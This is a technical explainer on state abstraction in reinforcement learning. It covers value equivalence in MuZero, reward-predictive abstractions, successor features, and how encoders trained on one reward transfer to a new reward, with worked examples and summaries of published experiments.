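They also prove that if some part of the state affects none of the values of the policies in $\Pi$, a model may give that part any dynamics. They compare such a part to the background of an image. Which parts qualify depends heavily on the policies in $\Pi$. Suppose a clock alternates between two hours, and at each step the agent earns 1 for pressing button $a$ and 0 for pressing $b$. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that always presses $a$ is worth 10 at either hour, and a model in which the clock has stopped gives the same value. But a policy that presses $a$ at the first hour and $b$ at the second is worth about 5.26 from the first hour and 4.74 from the second, while the model with the stopped clock gives 10 and 0.

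So a model that is correct for every policy must include this clock, although the reward doesn't depend on it and bisimulation would drop it. Li, Walsh and Littman's ordering of abstractions, which puts bisimulation above the $Q^\pi$ type, therefore holds only for policies that act alike in bisimilar states. An agent trained to press $a$ would have little reason to evaluate policies that depend on the clock, so its model could lose the clock.

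### What MuZero's loss requires

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known system of this kind. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe how it trains. Starting from an encoded state, the model predicts the next $K$ latent states, given the actions that the agent actually took. From each of these, the network predicts three quantities, and the loss penalises its errors on them:

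- the reward, compared with the reward the agent received;
- the policy, compared with how often a search through the model tried each action;
- the value, compared with the next $n$ real rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows them.

No term compares the predicted latent state with the next image or with the encoder's output for that image.

Grimm and colleagues analyse a simplified loss that omits the policy term:

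$$\ell(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(V_{t+k}-v(z_t^k)\big)^2+\big(r_{t+k}-\tilde r(z_t^k)\big)^2.$$

Here $z_t^k$ is the latent state after $k$ predicted steps, and $V_{t+k}$ is the value target. They prove that the square of the model's error under proper value equivalence for the agent's current policy is at most a constant times the average of this loss. Reducing the loss therefore lowers the upper bound on that error. The proof assumes that the largest value error in any state is at most a fixed multiple of the typical error in the states the policy visits.

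This result covers one policy, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires all deterministic policies. When Grimm and colleagues added the values of past policies to the loss, MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games rose slightly. Jinke He and colleagues found that the model's value errors grow as the policy being evaluated differs more from the policies that collected the training data.

The full MuZero loss is somewhat stricter than the simplified one. MuZero represents a value as probabilities over a range of bins, and Grimm and colleagues count each bin, and each component of the policy, as a separate function in $\mathcal V$. They suggest that this variety may cover roughly what planning requires in complex environments. For example, if an action leads to a state worth 5, the bins rule out a model that predicts a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, because it has the right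 average but puts the probability in the wrong bins. But all these targets come from one reward, so in the door A task none of the three terms requires the model to represent door B.

### After the reward changes

Suppose the owner now replaces the reward and supplies the new one exactly, for every state and action. This assumption favors the agent, because a reward that depends on door B cannot be defined on latent states that omit door B. The agent still plans with the old transitions.

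If the model's old rewards were also correct and $\Pi$ covered every action, value equivalence for a function $v$ comes down to

$$\sum_{s'}\big(\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,v(s')=0.$$

The errors in the predicted probabilities must cancel when weighted by $v$. They always cancel for a constant function, because the predicted and true probabilities each add up to 1. If they cancel for $v_1$ and $v_2$, they also cancel for any combination $c_1v_1+c_2v_2$. The set of all such combinations is called the span of the old functions. Grimm and colleagues prove that value equivalence extends to the whole span, and to policies formed by combining the old policies separately in each state.

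The guarantee doesn't generally extend to functions outside the span of the old ones. For any such function, there is a pattern of errors that cancels for all the old functions but not for the new one. If every outcome has some chance of occurring, adding a small amount of this pattern to the true probabilities gives a model that predicts the average of every old function correctly but gets the new one wrong. In deterministic worlds, the guarantee can extend further. If an action always leads to the state with the highest value under an old function, and no other state shares that value, the model must predict that state, because any other prediction would lower the average.

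The smallest example has one action that leads to state A or state B, each with probability 1/2. Both states are worth 1 under the old reward, and the agent has no further choices to make in either. A model that always predicts A therefore gives the exact value under the old reward. The table leaves out the discount and any immediate reward.

| Value of A | Value of B | True value of the action | Value in the model |
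|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The second row is in the span of the first, and the last two are not. If the agent also had a safe action worth 3, then in the third row it would take the 3 and give up an average of 5. If the safe action were worth 7, then in the fourth row the agent would turn it down for the same average of 5. More planning would not help, because the model contains no information about B.

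The distance between the new value function and the span limits the error. Let $e$ be the largest gap, in any state, between the new value function and the closest combination of the old functions and a constant. The combination contributes no error, and the absolute errors in the probabilities add up to at most 2, so one Bellman update is wrong by at most $2\gamma e$. Over a whole run, the error in the value of a policy is at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. In the third row, the closest constant to 0 and 10 is 5, so $e$ is 5 and the undiscounted limit for one step is 10. The actual error is 5, but it would be 10 if the action always led to B.

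Some changes of reward stay within the span. Doubling the reward doubles each policy's value function, and adding a constant to every reward adds a constant to each value function. Reversing the sign of the reward also reverses the sign of each value function, but the best policy changes, and the model may never have had to evaluate the new one. A bisimulation loses nothing when the sign is reversed.

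Changing the weights in a reward, as in the driving example, is safe if the model was value equivalent for each component separately. The value of a fixed policy under a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of its values under each reward. A model that gives the correct values for progress, collisions and steering is therefore correct for any weighting of the three, for the policies it covers, but training only on the total doesn't guarantee this.

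### Features shaped by value

An agent without a transition model faces the same limit in its features. The last layer of a value network usually computes a weighted sum of the features in the layer below:

$$\hat V(s)=w_1\phi_1(s)+w_2\phi_2(s)+\dots+w_d\phi_d(s).$$

Features can represent a value function exactly only if it lies in their span. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one feature is enough for a single policy, namely the value function itself with a weight of 1. They consider this representation unsatisfactory, though its training error is zero. Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value-Improvement Path*, consider Q-values, for which one feature per action is enough. A network that fits the Q-values perfectly will fit another value function at least as well as those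 few features could, and they show that no stronger guarantee is possible.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step at which door A is fully open. The optimal value is 10 at that position and falls by 10% with each position further away. A network with this value as its only feature is frozen, and the owner then asks for the door to stay half open. The new value function peaks in the middle of the door's range. Scaling the old feature and adding a constant still gives a function with its maximum at one end, so the agent can't represent the new values.

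The old value still identifies the position, however, because it is different at each of the ten positions. A new network with several layers on top could recover the position and learn the task, so failing the span condition shows only that a linear layer won't be enough. Such a network could not recover anything about door B.

If rewards are rare, there may be almost nothing to span. An agent that has never found a reward has a value function of zero everywhere, which any features can represent with weights of zero. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, show how this can stop learning altogether. In their idealised model, with $\Phi$ for the table of all features in all states, the features change at the rate

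$$\partial_t\Phi=\alpha\,\big(R+\gamma P\Phi w-\Phi w\big)\,w^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $R$ the expected rewards and $P$ the transition probabilities under the policy. The bracket is the prediction error. Since the weights $w$ multiply it, weights close to zero leave the features almost unchanged, whatever differences between states they have yet to capture.

The way a network learns can nevertheless leave more information in it than its final values require. Lyle and Rowland also study a network that makes many separate predictions of the same value from shared features through fixed weights. Without any reward, the features shrink towards zero, but as they do, they align with patterns in the environment's transitions, because each prediction is trained partly on the prediction for the next state. In their analysis of value functions alone, training directly on complete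 returns picks up no such information. The result for features depends on the fixed weights. When they let the weights change in a small grid world, a feature at first resembled one of the smooth patterns but later settled into a different, non-smooth one.

### How rich the training values must be

One fair defense of value equivalence is that it was never claimed to support transfer. Grimm and colleagues propose it for agents with limited capacity, which can't model everything and should use the capacity they have for the task. They prove that ordinary training on observed transitions can miss a model that is exact for the task, even when the agent can represent one. In their experiments, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, especially when capacity was very limited. A designer who expects new tasks can also enlarge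 $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$.

Recovering the true model this way takes many functions. Grimm and colleagues prove that, when the reward is known, it is enough to use one policy for each action and as many linearly independent functions as there are states. Functions are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. One of them can be the constant function, which adds no constraint because every model already predicts its expected value correctly.

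The room with two doors and a clock has 1,200 states. If the robot can open or close either door by one position, or wait, it has five actions, and the transition probabilities contain $5\times1{,}200\times1{,}199$, or 7,194,000, free numbers. Each new function gives at most one equation per state and action, or 6,000 in all. Under the door A reward, the value functions of policies that depend only on door A vary only with its ten positions, so they include at most nine independent functions besides the constant, however many of these policies the designer adds. Those nine give at most 54,000 equations, less than 1 per cent of the number needed.

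Policies that act on door B or the clock would add more value functions, and so would other rewards. Bellemare and colleagues consider a separate reward for being in each state, all evaluated under one random policy. The resulting value functions are the columns of $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$. This matrix is invertible, so its columns are linearly independent, and in the room they would supply all 1,200 functions. Such a complete set is impossible in a world of camera images, which has too many states.

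A designer can then use only a sample of values and a limited number of features. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the $d$ features with the lowest average error on a set of value functions span the set's top $d$ principal components, the directions in which those functions are largest on average. A task that is rare in the set, or whose values are small, contributes little to these directions, so the features may not capture it.

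Bellemare and colleagues also look for features that minimise the worst error over all policies. They need to consider only a finite set of extreme value functions, all defined for a single reward. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies but at most 1,024 extreme value functions, although finding even one is computationally hard in general. They note that the error depends on the reward as well as the transitions, so features that minimise the worst error under one reward need not do so under another.

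Random rewards are an easier way to add variety. Lyle and Rowland prove that, in an idealised setting with very many predictions and fixed weights, training on the values of random rewards keeps the features from collapsing even when the real reward is zero. The features this training favours have the lowest expected error for an unknown reward, if that reward is equally likely to point in any direction. Because this guarantee concerns error averaged over rewards, the features may still fail to capture a particular reward, such as one for door B.

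These extra predictions also compete with the original task for capacity. Dabney and colleagues prove that an agent does well in the long run if its features fit the value functions of the successive policies it follows while improving. If the features fit each function to within $\epsilon$, the agent's eventual loss is at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. All these functions belong to the current reward, so features for predicting other rewards need not help. On the Atari games, an agent that also predicted the values of its own past policies did better in the long run than one that predicted the values of random rewards, though the agent predicting random rewards did best in some games where rewards are hard to find. A designer who judges training by performance on the current task therefore has little reason to choose the kind that would preserve other variables.

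A designer who can name the variables that future rewards will depend on needs far fewer functions than it takes to determine the full model. If the variables are the positions of the two doors, they have 100 combinations, so 100 independent functions of the positions span every value function that depends on the doors alone. A model that is value equivalent for these functions, and for one policy per action, can plan for any reward that depends only on the two doors, though it may still be wrong about the clock.

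## Small problems in which every abstraction can be checked

In a very small world, researchers can try every abstraction to find out how an ordinary one fares on an ordinary new task, which a worst-case proof does not show. Nine states, for example, can be grouped in 21,147 ways, few enough for a computer to plan with each grouping and count the reward.

Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, used this method to compare two kinds of abstraction. A reward-maximizing abstraction keeps only enough information to act optimally in its original task. A reward-predictive abstraction keeps enough to predict the expected rewards from any sequence of actions. The way they built the new tasks explains why the title's claim doesn't contradict the proofs that an abstraction perfect for one reward can be useless for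 another.

### The column world

The first example is a 3 × 3 grid in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. It earns 1 when it steps from the centre column into the right column. A reward-predictive abstraction of this column world has three groups, one for each column. It can ignore the row, because a given sequence of moves earns the same rewards from every cell of a column. A reward-maximizing abstraction can put all nine cells in one group, because moving right is the best action in every cell.

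The single group gives poor predictions, however. Three of the nine cells are in the centre column, so on average a move to the right earns 1/3. From the left column, two moves to the right really earn 0 and then 1, but the model predicts 1/3 both times. Lehnert and colleagues measure such mistakes by the reward-sequence error,

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|r_{n,t}-\hat r_{n,t}\big|,$$

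where $r_{n,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of test run $n$ and $\hat r_{n,t}$ is the prediction. The two moves to the right add up to an error of 1. With the three columns, the error is zero on every run.

Two tasks use the same grid. In Task A, the agent should always move right. In Task B, the reward is in a different column and a barrier is in a different place, so the agent must know its column to choose between left and right. The three-column abstraction works for both tasks, although the agent needs a new policy for Task B, while the single-group abstraction works only for Task A.

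A simplified Task B shows the size of the loss. Suppose there is no barrier, the agent starts in the left or right column with equal probability, and entering the centre column earns 1 and ends the episode. An agent that observes its column earns 1 on its first move. An agent that puts both columns in a single group and always takes the same action earns 1 from one side but pushes against the wall forever from the other, for an average of 0.5. Choosing between left and right at random on every step would earn about 0.91 with a discount factor of 0.9, since a wrong move here wastes only one step.

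### Every grouping of nine states

For the full test, Lehnert and colleagues used three sets of nine-state tasks: column worlds, 100 tasks with random rewards and transitions, and grid worlds that combined two reward locations with four arrangements of walls. They picked one task at random and scored every abstraction on it, first by the total reward of the policy planned with that abstraction over 20 runs of 10 steps, and separately by the reward-sequence error over 20 random walks of the same length. They then took the top 5 per cent on each score, about 1,057 abstractions, and measured how much reward these earned on the remaining tasks.

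In all three sets, the abstractions with the lowest prediction error earned more on the new tasks than those that had earned the most on the original task. This was also true among the 3,025 abstractions with exactly three groups, though the advantage shrank in the grid worlds.

Reward on one task is a poor guide for choosing an abstraction. An agent can follow the rule "always move right" with any of the 21,147 abstractions, so success in Task A gives almost no reason to prefer any one of them. Prediction error separates them much better, because predicting correctly for every sequence of moves requires an abstraction that distinguishes the columns.

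The design of the random tasks also helped the predictive abstractions. Lehnert and colleagues generated 100 tasks with three states each, then expanded each task to nine states, using the same mapping from the nine states to the original three every time. An abstraction that recovers this hidden mapping from one task is therefore also a bisimulation for the other 99.

The grid worlds are a stricter test because they have no hidden grouping, so an agent should ideally know its exact cell. Abstractions with low prediction error still performed best there. Some of this advantage probably came from keeping more groups rather than choosing better ones. Splitting a group tends to improve predictions, so the abstractions with the lowest error will often be the finer ones, and Lehnert and colleagues found several with six or seven groups that allowed near-optimal behaviour. They attribute the smaller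 advantage at three groups to three being too few for navigation, whichever score is used to choose them.

### When a row carries the reward

The column abstraction transfers from Task A to Task B because neither task distinguishes between the cells of a column. It would not be useful for tasks arranged in rows, as Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge, and how badly it fails there depends on the row.

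If the centre row is rewarded, the world is the simplified Task B turned on its side. An agent in the top row must go down and an agent in the bottom row must go up, but the abstraction records only the column, so the agent does no better than it did with a single group in Task B. If it takes one fixed action in each column, it averages at most 0.5, while an agent that sees its cell earns 1.

If the reward is for reaching the top row, the agent can act optimally without knowing its row, because moving up is the best action from every cell below the top. However, its predictions of when the reward will arrive are wrong.

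Results for single goal cells are equally mixed. The agent can take a shortest route to any cell in the top or bottom row by moving to the goal's column and then going up or down. These goals lie against a wall, so the agent can choose the right direction without knowing its row. For a goal in the centre row, it can't tell whether to go up or down. The column abstraction therefore serves six of the nine possible goals, even though it discards the row completely. In a 10 × 10 grid, it would serve only 20 of the 100 goals. Success on a few new goals in a tiny grid is thus weak evidence that an abstraction has kept the relevant variable.

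The reuse condition, that the new reward be constant within every group, guarantees success, but few rewards meet it. If each of the nine cells has a reward of either 0 or 1, there are 512 possible reward functions, and only 8 are constant within every column. The column worlds and the random tasks all meet the condition by design. Their transitions also change from task to task, so the new transitions had to be consistent with the groups too. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, state that latent states suit transfer only if the new task preserves the equivalences between states. A reward for the centre row breaks these equivalences in the column world, as a reward for door B does in the room.

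Preserving the timing of rewards still has an advantage over preserving good behaviour alone. Lehnert and Littman give an example with three states and one action, which moves the agent from the first state to the second, then to the third, where it stays and earns 1 per step. Because there is only one action, merging states can't harm the agent's behaviour, but it can make reward predictions wrong. If an abstraction merges the first two states, then on a run that visits each of them once, the agent leaves the merged state half the time. A model built from that run predicts expected rewards of 0, 1/2 and 3/4 for the first three steps, while the real rewards from the first state are 0, 0 and 1. A reward-predictive abstraction has to keep the two states apart, and the agent will need that distinction if a later task adds a choice that depends on the time left.

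Because the definition covers only expected rewards, it allows a state that leads to a guaranteed reward of 0.5 to merge with one that leads to an equal chance of 0 or 1. The $Q^\pi$ type shares this gap, but bisimulation does not. The gap cannot arise in the column world, because every move there has only one possible outcome. If two states earn the same rewards for every sequence of moves, so do the states reached by making the same move from each.

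### Model Features and one misplaced state

Lehnert and Littman (2018), in *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning*, had already described a way to learn such groups that avoids this gap. It uses successor features, which are the discounted sum of the latent states an agent expects to pass through under a policy $\pi$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s_1)+\gamma\phi(s_2)+\gamma^2\phi(s_3)+\dots\,\big|\,s_1=s,\ a_1=a,\ \pi\big].$$

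If each latent state names a group, the successor features are discounted counts of visits to each group. The method trains the encoder until its output can predict both the immediate reward and the successor features. The groups provably form a bisimulation if every state belongs wholly to one group, the policy tries every possible transition, and the fit is exact.

Their transfer test used tasks with 50 states in 5 hidden groups and four actions. They trained an encoder on one task, froze it, and drew 20 new tasks with the same groups but new random rewards and transitions. For each one, they relearned only the reward model and the successor features, then predicted the values of three policies. The errors were small compared with the possible range of values, which was 0 to 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, but they were larger than the error bound of about 0.0002 on the training task.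 This suggests that the encoder had fit some details specific to that task.

In a second version, Lehnert and Littman moved one randomly chosen state to a different group in each new task. Errors rose significantly, although most stayed below 2. They call this low because random predictions could be wrong by as much as 10, but that comparison is generous. Each combination of group and action gave a reward of 1 with a probability of only 0.1, so under a policy that picks actions at random, the average value across such tasks is $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$. For that policy, predicting zero everywhere would be wrong by 1 on average. The test shows that misplacing 1 state in 50 is enough to make value predictions visibly worse, but it doesn't measure the reward an agent would earn by planning with them.

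Their error bound is useful for checking an encoder before reuse. For any policy, the error in the predicted Q-values is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\varepsilon_\psi(1+\gamma)\,\lVert r_\phi\rVert_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in predicting immediate rewards from the features, $\varepsilon_\psi$ is the largest error for the successor features, and $\lVert r_\phi\rVert_\infty$ is the size of the largest reward weight. If only the reward changes, $\varepsilon_\psi$ stays the same. A designer can therefore fit the new reward to the frozen features and look at the worst error. If the new reward is for stepping into the top row, moving up earns 1 from some cells of a column and 0 from others. The best single prediction for the column is 0.5, so $\varepsilon_r$ is 0.5 and the first term alone allows an error of 5.

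### Agents that keep several abstractions

A single abstraction is not much use if the tasks have different structures, so Lehnert and colleagues gave an agent a growing collection of abstractions and let it choose among them. Each agent faced a sequence of 20 tasks. Every task was built from a cycle of three states, in which one action moved the agent to the next state and one of the three moves earned a reward. The researchers shuffled the action labels and the position of the reward, then expanded each task to nine states using one of two hidden groupings. About 75 per cent of the tasks used one grouping, and the rest used the other.

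The agent's prior probability of using an abstraction $\phi$ on task $t$ was

$$\Pr(\phi)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{c(\phi)}{t-1+\alpha} & \text{if it has used }\phi\text{ on }c(\phi)\text{ earlier tasks,}\\[2ex]\dfrac{\alpha}{t-1+\alpha} & \text{if }\phi\text{ is new.}\end{cases}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 and the agent has used one abstraction on seven of the first ten tasks, it assigns that abstraction a prior probability of 7/11 on the next task, and a new abstraction a probability of 1/11. It multiplies each prior by $e^{-\beta\ell(\phi)}$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the abstraction $\phi$ suits the current task and $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss counts. One version of the agent used a loss based on reward prediction, and the other used the largest drop in value that planning with the abstraction causes in any state.

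In 100 sequences, the agent with the predictive loss found the two hidden groupings and estimated their frequencies correctly. The agent with the reward-maximizing loss could also earn the optimal reward, but only by storing at least four or five abstractions. With a large $\alpha$, it stored a separate abstraction for almost every task. Both agents had the full tables of rewards and transitions and no penalty for creating a new abstraction, so they could earn the same reward while storing different sets of abstractions.

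The next experiment removed these advantages. The agents had to learn by trial and error in two mirror-image 10 × 10 mazes, with a reward of 1 at the goal. Lehnert and colleagues added an irrelevant variable to each maze. In some tasks every cell could be light or dark, and in others the cells of the right half could be red, green or blue. Either way, 100 cells became 200 states, and the agents received each state only as a number from 0 to 199. The predictive agent learned its groups through successor features, while the reward-maximizing agent grouped states with similar Q-values. Each agent had 200 episodes per task.

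| Task | Maze | Irrelevant variable | Predictive agent | Reward-maximizing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Light or dark | Learns a new abstraction | Learns a new abstraction |
| 2 | B | Colour | Learns a new abstraction | Learns a new abstraction |
| 3 | A | Light or dark | Reuses the one from Task 1 | Reuses the one from Task 1 |
| 4 | B | Light or dark | Reuses the one from Task 1 | Learns a new abstraction |
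| 5 | A | Colour | Reuses the one from Task 2 | Learns a new abstraction |

On Tasks 3, 4 and 5, the predictive agent took only a few episodes to identify which of its abstractions applied, so it learned faster. The reward-maximizing agent's abstractions helped it only on Task 3, which is identical to Task 1. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that this agent had in effect memorised a solution to each task.

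Discarding light and colour was safe because neither affected the reward in any of the five tasks. Suppose a sixth task gave the agent a button that gives a reward of 1 in a light cell and -1 in a dark one. Cells switch between light and dark at random, so an agent that can see the difference would press only in the light and average 0.5 per step. An agent using the abstraction from Task 1 would average zero whether or not it pressed.

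This agent would eventually recover, because it always runs an extra learner on the original 200 states alongside those that use its abstractions. Lehnert and colleagues consider that learner critical, since an agent that compresses a task before learning it is likely to choose a poor abstraction. The agent would recover by learning from the uncompressed input again, which an agent with a frozen encoder cannot do.

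Their last test, on guitar scales, compares the abstraction with successor features. The same note can be played at several places on a guitar's fretboard, and the reward-predictive abstraction puts all these places in one group. The agent first learned the scale C-D-E-F-G-A-B, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong note, and then the scale A-B-C-D-E-F-G. In the run they plot, the agent that reused the abstraction played the second scale correctly after ten episodes, while an agent that reused its old successor features had not yet learned it. Successor features count visits under one policy, and the second scale needs a different policy. The groups carry over because the places that produce each note are the same in any scale. They would not work for a task that required playing the scale in the lowest octave, because the abstraction treats the octaves as equivalent.

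### Keeping every variable that some task needed

Another approach is to build a single abstraction for many tasks. Walsh and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this in 2006, extending earlier work by Jong and Stone on finding variables that the best policy can ignore. The algorithm first solves a sample of source tasks and builds an abstraction of each one, using any of the five types in Li, Walsh and Littman's ordering. It treats a variable as irrelevant to a task if that task's abstraction merges every pair of states that differ only in that variable. It then keeps every variable that is relevant to at least one source task and uses the resulting abstraction for the target task.

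Walsh and colleagues call this rule for combining tasks "safe". It can only add variables, so no source task loses what it needed. Checking variables one at a time adds further protection. In the two-bit world, the coarsest bisimulation keeps only whether the bits are equal. Changing either bit alone changes whether they are equal, so this algorithm would keep both bits. An agent could then learn the new reward for the first bit without any loss.

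The grid of positions, Color and Counter illustrates the algorithm, with each type of abstraction keeping a different set of variables. The target tasks have the same layout and differ only in how many values Color and Counter can take. The speedup ratio is the time needed to find an optimal policy without transfer divided by the time needed with it. The ratio is at least 1 with $Q^*$ or $a^*$ abstractions. The $\pi^*$ abstractions, which keep only X, compress the most, but in this example they are worse than using no abstraction. Their ratio is 0 because the agent never finds an optimal policy for the target.

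For the first four types, the theorem states that the best policy on the combined abstraction is optimal in the target task. This is consistent with the proof that value-based groupings can fail when the reward changes, because the theorem assumes a large number of source tasks from the same distribution as the target. With enough source tasks, the sample will include tasks that require the same distinctions between states as the target.

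That assumption is hard to meet when the important task is rare. Suppose 5 per cent of tasks involve door B. A sample of 20 source tasks would miss door B with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. With 60 source tasks, this falls to about 5 per cent. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample or a rare target may leave the algorithm without the variables it needs. A large sample takes more work, because the value-based types require the agent to solve every source task first. It may also leave little to discard, because a single unusual task is enough to keep a variable permanently.

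### Keys, doors and stars

*MDP Abstraction with Successor Features* (Han, Wooldridge and Tschiatschek, 2021) compared abstractions built from a reward with one built without a reward. Han and Tschiatschek later published the method at a conference, in *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features* (2022). The agent moves through three or four connected rooms, where it can pick up keys and stars and use the keys to open doors. A reward is a list of three weights, one each for picking up a key, opening a door and picking up a star.

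The two reward-based methods merged states whose optimal Q-values were similar, either for every action or for a shared best action. The reward-free method started from three given skills: opening a door, finding a key and finding a star. It merged states from which these skills were likely to end in the same places. Every method had a threshold for how similar two states must be, and a higher threshold gave fewer abstract states. Han and colleagues then planned with each abstraction under four conditions:

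| Condition | Reward used to build the reward-based abstractions | Reward used for planning |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, many rewards | Keys, doors and stars | Keys, doors and stars |
| Same task, few rewards | Doors | Doors |
| New task with overlap | Keys and doors | Doors and stars |
| New task without overlap | Stars | Keys |

The reward-free abstraction did well in all four conditions with few abstract states. The reward-based abstractions did worse when the planning reward differed from the one used to build them.

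The failure occurred even though the old reward partly depended on the variables in the new one. In the four-room layout, each of the first three rooms contains a key and the last contains the star. The agent needs keys to reach the star, so there is reason to expect an exact abstraction to represent them. The threshold is one likely cause of the loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a star worth 1 is worth less than 0.1 from 22 or more steps away. A threshold of 0.1 then lets the method merge all states that far away, including states that differ in whether the agent holds a key.

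The reward-free method had an advantage in this comparison because the experimenters supplied skills for keys, doors and stars, and every test reward was a weighted sum of exactly those three things. The guarantee that Han and colleagues prove likewise applies only to rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. For those rewards, it limits the loss compared with the best the agent could do using the given skills. It doesn't cover a reward for reaching an empty corner of a room, because no feature describes the corner and no skill leads there.

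## Experiments that reuse a reward-shaped encoder on a new reward

To see what a reward-shaped encoder discards, researchers can train it on one reward, change the reward, and test what the agent can still learn. They use this method when observations are camera images, because they can't list all the states or try every way of grouping them. Three experiments from 2020 to 2022 used versions of it. These experiments are dated, since their networks and simulations were far smaller than current ones, but they show how hard it is to design a test that an encoder could fail.

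### What each term of the bisimulation loss does

Deep Bisimulation for Control, the method of Zhang and colleagues, stores up to a million past moments in memory. At each training step it draws 128 of them, shuffles a copy of the batch, and matches the two lists to form pairs. The loss compares the distance between a pair's two latent states with a target, which is the difference in reward plus $\gamma W_2$, the discounted distance between the two predicted next latent states. Each prediction is a Gaussian distribution with a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$, and the distance between two of them is

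$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert_2^2+\lVert\Sigma_i^{1/2}-\Sigma_j^{1/2}\rVert_F^2.$$

Suppose the robot earned 0.8 at one moment and 0.3 at the other, and the two predictions have the same spread but centres 2 apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target distance is $0.5+0.99\times2=2.48$. If the encoder currently places the two images 3 apart, the update moves them closer together.

The second term of the target passes information about later rewards back to earlier states. A bent knee may earn the same reward as a straight one now, but if it leads to a fall, the latent states that follow the two poses will differ, and that difference will change the target.

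The targets are noisy because they use the recorded rewards and actions for each pair. Two images of the same posture can get a positive target because the robot moved differently afterwards. Many of the actions also come from earlier, worse versions of the policy. The encoder may therefore keep some distinctions that the exact on-policy metric for the final policy would drop.

The encoder is also trained on two losses besides the metric loss, the error in the Q-values and the error in predicting the next latent state. A test of the finished encoder therefore measures the combined effect of all three.

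### From walking to standing and running

To test a change of reward, Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder on a simulated two-legged robot, the walker, with a reward for walking. Coloured circles drifted across the background as distractors. They then froze the encoder and trained new policies on its output, one with a reward for standing and one with a reward for running. They repeated this with 10 random seeds.

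They present the results as learning curves and conclude that the walking representation is sufficient for both new rewards. In discussing the results, they give no final scores and don't say how close the new policies came to policies trained with their own encoders. They also don't claim that the bisimulation encoder transferred better than the alternatives. In the experiments on backgrounds, they compared it with networks of the same architecture trained by reconstruction or by a contrastive loss, which rewards a network for telling true future observations from false ones. Training those networks on walking, then freezing them and reusing them for the new rewards, would show whether the bisimulation loss helped with the change of reward or merely did no harm. A frozen network with random weights would show how much the new policies could learn from an untrained encoder.

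A separate check suggests why the transfer worked. Zhang and colleagues averaged ten images whose latent states lay close together. In the result, the robot was sharp and the background was blurred, so neighbouring latent states shared a posture but not a background. The rewards for standing and running both depend on the robot's posture and movement, so an encoder that keeps posture in such detail retains most of the information needed to predict either one.

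The causal-ancestor theorem also predicts success for both new rewards, and a walker probably comes close to meeting the theorem's condition. Zhang and colleagues expect failure when the task is picking up objects, but they argued for this without running the experiment.

Running it would require objects and a robot that can grasp them, but a simpler test could use the existing simulation. With the same camera and robot, the new reward could be for standing still while a particular circle is in the left half of the image and for running while the circle is in the right half. The loss pulls together the encodings of images that differ only in their circles, so a new policy using an encoder that has minimised this loss could not tell when to stand and when to run. If the policy learned the task anyway, the encoder would have kept information about the circle's position that the loss did not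 require.

### A combination lock with a broken dial

*Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) came closer to such a test. The agent has to open a lock with three digit dials, which it sees as an image made from photographs of handwritten digits. In the training task, it earns a reward when the left and middle dials both show 9. The right dial is broken and spins at random, so its digit doesn't matter. The lock has 1,000 combinations, but the agent needs to distinguish only the 100 settings of the left and middle dials.

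Their method extends the reward-predictive abstractions from the nine-state experiments to images. Like the algorithm of Givan, Dean and Greig, it starts with one large group and splits it repeatedly, first by reward, but it uses neural networks to predict the quantities it compares. Later splits depend on how often the agent will visit each group. When a round produces no new splits, a final network learns to assign each image to its group.

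The method is exact only if every prediction error is small compared with the threshold for splitting a group. Larger errors can put an image in the wrong group or create a spurious group of very few images. With 10,000 recorded runs of random actions, the method set aside less than 0.5 per cent of the images as spurious and found exactly the 100 groups the task requires. On the training task, then, the encoder discarded the right digit almost perfectly.

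The researchers froze this network and trained only a single linear layer on top of it for three new locks:

| New lock | Change in how it works | Rewarded combination | Right digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped digits | The first action swaps the left and middle digits | 5, 6, any | Irrelevant |
| Reversed dial | The middle dial turns the other way | 7, 4, any | Irrelevant |
| Left dial broken | The left dial spins at random and the right one works | Any, 9, 9 | Relevant |

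All three change the dynamics as well as the reward. The first two still satisfy the reuse condition because the new reward is the same for all ten right digits, and so is the group each action leads to. The third breaks the condition because the encoder has discarded a digit that now matters and kept one that no longer does.

Over 20 seeds and 100 episodes per task, the agent that reused the learned grouping through a frozen encoder earned more reward per step on all three locks than two agents that used DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. One DQN agent started from random weights. The other started from the weights it had learned on the training lock and continued to adjust all of them, and it did worse than the one that started from random weights. It first repeated its old solution, which was wrong for every new lock, and then had to unlearn it.

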